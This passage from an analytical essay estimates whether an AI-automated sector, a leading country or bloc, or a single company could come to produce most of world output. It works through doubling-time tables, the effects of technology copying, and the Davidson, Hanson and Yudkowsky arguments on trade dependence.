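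| GATE | Replace the planner's investment with what investors are likely to spend, and add price rises in tight markets | Keep the cost of fast investment, and include the fixed input |
| Hanson | Use actual computer prices | Test a slower fall in computer prices |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Raise the cost of an AI worker in line with demand | Include construction delays, and give China's growth less weight |
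| Binder, self-reproduction rate | Add outside investment | Allow for costlier mining and energy |
| Binder, two-part model | Divide outside investment by the rise in input prices | Lower the self-reproduction rate for costlier mining and energy |
| Binder, 71 industries | Allow extra imports, which speed up the first doubling | Add costlier mining; trade needs no correction |

Suppose a forecast applies Forethought's one-year doubling to a sector that starts at one per cent of the outside economy. The sector matches the outside economy in size after 6.6 years. If the first three doublings take two years each, as the historical precedents suggest, and the rest take 14 months each, in line with a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, the sector catches up after a little over ten years. If strong outside investment cuts the first three doublings to nine months each, it catches up after 6.5 years.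 The two adjusted dates differ by almost four years, entirely because of what the sector can obtain from outside before it reaches eight per cent of the outside economy's size.

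## Judging whether the sector could outgrow the rest of the world

An AI-directed sector that keeps doubling eventually reaches the majority threshold, where the sector, or the country or bloc that holds it, produces more than half of world output. If the larger side then grows at the same rate as the rest of the world, it keeps a narrow majority, but if it grows faster, its share rises towards 100 per cent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that AI could cause this faster growth, so that one country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone.

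An estimate takes four steps.

1. Calculate how large the sector must be to give its country or bloc a majority.
2. Decide whether growth speeds up with size, and which countries would trade with each other.
3. Measure the leader's head start in doublings, allowing for how fast others copy its technology.
4. List what the leader would still have to buy from the countries it is leaving behind.

### The size and date of a majority

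Set world output at 100, and suppose a country produces h of it. An AI-directed sector then adds S of new output, a fraction f of it inside that country, while nothing else grows. The country reaches half of the new total when

S = (100 − 2h) ÷ (2f − 1)

The United States produces about 25 of the 100. The table shows when it would reach a majority if the sector started at 1 and doubled every year.

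| Share of the sector in the United States | Sector output needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 58% | 313 | 8.3 |
| 50% or less | no amount is enough | never |

The third row uses the American share of AI investment in Goldman Sachs's 2026 estimate. That investment is mostly in data centres, and the American share of investment in robot factories and mines could be very different. Location matters because a factory in Germany adds to German output, and the German government can tax it, even if an American company owns it.

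Davidson gives a rougher argument that one country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. China, starting from about 20 per cent, would reach 67 per cent. But Britain started from a tiny share. By Maddison's estimates it still produced only about 9 per cent of world output in 1870, so throughout its rise it could buy cotton and sell cloth in a world economy at least ten times its size. The United States could not do the same on the way to 73 per cent, because the rest of the world's economy would become smaller than its own.

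A bloc of countries might already outproduce the rest of the world. Davidson says the United States and its allies produce more than half of world output, which is true at market exchange rates. But at purchasing power parity, which is closer to physical quantities, the advanced economies together produce only about two-fifths, so it is doubtful that this bloc has most of the world's industrial capacity.

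### Why the line is at half

Davidson's main argument concerns growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. If output starts at Y₀ and c is a constant, then after t years it is

Y₀ ÷ (1 − cY₀t)

The next table applies this to two pairs of economies that do not trade with each other. It sets c so that an economy with 60 per cent of world output initially grows 6 per cent a year, and one with 25 per cent initially grows 2.5 per cent.

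| Years | Share of an economy that starts at 60%, facing a bloc with 40% | Share of an economy that starts at 25%, facing a bloc with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 63% | 19% |
| 10 | 69% | 10% |
| 13 | 77% | 1% |

Over thirteen years, the smaller economy's output grows from 25 to 37, while the bloc's grows from 75 to 3,000. Soon afterwards the formula gives the bloc infinite output, so the formula can describe only part of any real growth path.

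When countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the whole trading group. Davidson therefore argues that the United States, with 25 per cent of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world, because the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and grow faster. A group producing more than half of world output would not face this problem, since no rival group could be larger.

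Davidson also doubts that the United States could raise its share from 25 per cent to a majority by bargaining. Its share would shrink if it refused to trade, so it could not insist on favourable terms, and an obvious compromise would leave everyone's share unchanged.

The 50 per cent line depends on three further conditions.

- **The rest of the world trades as one bloc.** If the other 75 per cent split into five closed groups of 15 per cent each, a country with 25 per cent would be the largest group and would pull ahead of all of them.
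- **Both sides have equally good technology.** If the leader grows m times as fast as a rival of the same size would, the line falls to 1 ÷ (1 + m). With m = 2 it is 33 per cent, and with m = 3 it is 25 per cent.
- **Size has a strong effect on growth.** Suppose doubling an economy's size raises its growth rate by only 7 per cent. An economy with 60 per cent of world output that starts by doubling every year would still pull ahead, but its lead over the rest would take nine years to double. By then its own output would have grown about 30,000-fold. Energy would probably run short long before that.

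### If growth is only exponential

Reinvestment alone does not raise the growth rate. In Binder's calculations, a large automated economy has the same self-reproduction rate as a small one that uses the same methods. Two economies with a rate of 0.6 per year would both double every 1.2 years and stay the same size relative to each other indefinitely. Raising the rate mainly requires better technology. Size could help with this, because a larger economy can do more research, but technology is also what other countries can most easily copy.

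A head start can still produce a large gap. If two economies follow the same path and one is some years ahead, the ratio between them is

2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

In Davidson's example, two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year and one is 50 per cent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead of the other. The table shows what happens if both speed up and the leader stays 14 years ahead.

| Doubling time that both eventually reach | Leader's output relative to its rival's | Leader's share of the two |
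|---|---|---|
| 23 years, as at the start | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 73% |
| 5 years | 7 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 128 times | 99% |

If growth never sped up, the leader's share would stay at 60 per cent. If growth sped up and then settled at a doubling every two years, the leader's share would rise to 99 per cent and stop there.

The same formula applies to a country that automates first. Starting from 25 per cent of world output, the United States would have to gain 1.6 doublings on the rest of the world to reach half, and 8.2 doublings to reach 99 per cent. If its output doubled every year while the rest of the world's stayed constant, it would need a head start of about a year and a half for the first and about eight years for the second.

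### Goods that no country makes alone

One objection is that a country with most of the world's output may still lack something essential. The standard example is ASML, a Dutch company, which makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to develop its own versions of these machines before its factories could make more of those chips.

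Davidson accepts that suddenly breaking off trade would reduce a leading country's output, but thinks the country might accept the loss. If the break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with over half of world output would still have over half. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its old level in 1.6 years. The country could also separate gradually, building replacements for its imports while it continued to trade, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. Threatening to leave might even win it a trade deal that avoided the loss and still let it pull ahead.

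The reply depends on both sides losing about the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the rest have 40. If the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls only to a half, each side ends up with 20 per cent of the original world total, and the leader loses its majority. The quick recovery also assumes that the leader can keep doubling without the missing good. If it can't, its growth slows to the pace at which it can make chips, as in the earlier example of a sector with a fixed chip supply. Gradual separation is therefore more believable, though it gives other countries time to respond, for instance by limiting sales of the equipment the leader needs to make replacements.

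### Copying

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover new methods, while the others can learn from its results. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, or take apart a robot they buy to learn how it works.

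A government could try to stop this by banning sales, but its own companies would resist. When an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both gain. Other German firms also learn from the sale, but the seller has no reason to count that against it. A government that wanted the largest possible share of world output would have to block many sales that made its own citizens richer.

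Most factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, which makes the problem harder. Davidson expects American AI systems to earn the most by directing workers in countries such as Germany to build robots in existing factories. Those robots would then build more robots there. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for this work, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. Either way, much of the new industry would be abroad. In the table of majority dates, the United States never reaches half if half or more of the sector is abroad.

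How much copying narrows the gap depends on how long it takes compared with the leader's doubling time. If rivals need three years to reproduce a new kind of factory, a leader that doubles every ten years will have grown to only 1.2 times its original size by then, while one that doubles every year will have grown to eight times. Human engineers would not copy machines faster just because the leader's economy was growing faster. Engineers with AI nearly as good as the leader's might, and they would have the finished product to learn from. The size of the leader's advantage in AI therefore matters more than its secrecy about a particular machine.

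Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Such an effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. It might also come from a small group that had seized power. Davidson is unsure whether copying would keep such a country or bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

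Members of a bloc might also worry that they could be left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Even a 90 per cent share might not last, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, shares would stay the same, so the claims would preserve a country's existing dominance but not create it.

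### Could one company do it?

A company would start from a much smaller share. In Davidson's example, an AI company gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, based on world output of $100 trillion and a capital-output ratio of 4. Buying all of that at $1 trillion a year would take 400 years even if prices did not rise, so buying a majority is not feasible. The company would have to use its capital to produce more capital instead.

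Growing from $1 trillion of capital to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings (log₂ 400). Davidson allows nine months before a rival catches up in AI, so the capital would have to double about once a month.

| Doubling time | Time to match $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years |
| 5.5 months, the middle of Binder's range for better methods | 4.0 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years |
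| 14 months, for round-the-clock plants after construction delays | 10.1 years |

The starting sum matters less than the doubling time. With $10 trillion, the company would need 5.3 doublings, which would take more than five years at one a year, still far longer than nine months. The target may be too high, though, because the $400 trillion includes houses and shops. If the company started with $1 trillion and only had to match, say, $50 trillion of industrial capital, it would need 5.6 doublings. But the calculation assumes the rest of the world doesn't grow, and rivals with good AI would be building too.

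Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, and so thought the company was unlikely to succeed. In a later note in the essay, Davidson now thinks the calculation should start from the more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Such AI might design machines that reproduce much faster, which makes the company's success more plausible. The essay's overall judgement is still that success is possible but unlikely.

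A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals, while a country has to stop thousands of firms from making such sales. But the company needs its government's permission to keep growing, and a government would have strong security reasons to step in before a private firm owned most of the world's industry.

### Hanson's case against growing alone

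The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 growth model treats the world as one economy, doubts that a small part of the world could outgrow the rest. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) argues that people who think about the future expect too much self-sufficiency. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Factories assemble parts from distant places, and progress in each industry relies on progress in the others. Chips get harder to improve every year, for example, but a richer world can spend more on improving them. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones.

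In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. He adds that single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* argues similarly that cities work well because people get thousands of details right, and that better technology improves them gradually, so no city suddenly pulls far ahead of the others.

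Hanson debated the question in 2008 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mostly discussed a single AI project that improves its own software. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a local leap in capability within weeks or hours. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson replies that such a project would have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world, including all the other AI systems. A sector of mines and factories that grows over several years does not need such a sudden leap, but it depends on suppliers much more than software does.

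#### How far automation removes the dependence

In the debate, Yudkowsky accepts part of Hanson's argument. If a group creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 per cent better speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 per cent. The group can pull ahead only if it brings most of its supply chain inside, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky's example is a factory that needs few outside suppliers because it builds things from individual atoms, including solar cells and copies of itself. Someone sent back to 1950 with a modern computer could not take over the world, because they would have no chip factories, but someone with Yudkowsky's factory might.

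Automation would gradually let the sector make more of its own inputs. Yudkowsky points out that a machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere. If outside suppliers can sell the sector only a fixed amount each year, and the sector makes a fraction q of its own equipment, it can add at most 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as much equipment each year as it could from that supply alone.

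| Share of its equipment the sector makes | Largest increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 |

A sector that starts at one per cent of the outside economy's size needs 6.6 doublings to match it. If outside supply never grew, making 90 per cent of its own equipment would not be enough, and making 99 per cent would be only just enough. If outside supply did grow, the sector could grow further, but outside suppliers would be growing too.

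Hanson also argues that automated production might remain spread around the world. The capacity of a bulk-materials plant rises with the volume of its equipment, while its cost rises with the equipment's surface area, so a plant with eight times the capacity costs only about four times as much. A plant a thousandth of the normal size would cost a hundredth as much, or ten times as much per unit of output. A small sector that made everything itself would therefore have higher unit costs in many industries, though this disadvantage would shrink as the sector grew. Yudkowsky replies that small general-purpose building blocks that rearrange themselves on demand could make production more local, though designs would still come from everywhere.

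Hanson's argument is strongest against a company or a young sector, and it is consistent with the doubling table. At one doubling a year, the company needs almost nine years of access to suppliers who can see what it is doing. The argument is much weaker against a bloc that already produces most of the world's output, because such a bloc contains most of the division of labour that Hanson describes. An economy can also depend on trade and still gain share, as South Korea did for decades. That dependence becomes a limit when suppliers charge much more, refuse to sell, or cannot expand fast enough.

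#### What evidence would help

No automated economy exists to test either view, but several measurements would help once factories began to run themselves.

| What to measure | Favours one group pulling ahead | Favours the world growing together |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment the sector buys from outside | The share keeps falling, and no essential item stays on the list | A few items such as chipmaking machines stay on the list for several doublings |
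| Where new automated factories open | Well over half are in one country or bloc | They are spread roughly in line with existing industry |
| Time rivals take to copy a new factory or robot | Several doubling times | Less than one doubling time |
| Growth of large and small automated economies with similar technology | The larger ones grow faster | They grow at about the same rate |
| Sales of the best AI and machines | The leader keeps them at home | Companies sell them to anyone who will pay |

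The copying time is probably the most useful of these, because people could start measuring it before any sector was large. It has to be divided by the leader's doubling time, since a one-year delay hardly matters if the leader doubles every 20 years but halves a follower's relative size if the leader doubles every year. Falling purchases from outside are harder to interpret. The sector may have learned to make its own equipment, or high prices or export bans may have cut it off. If it had been cut off, its growth would slow at the same time.
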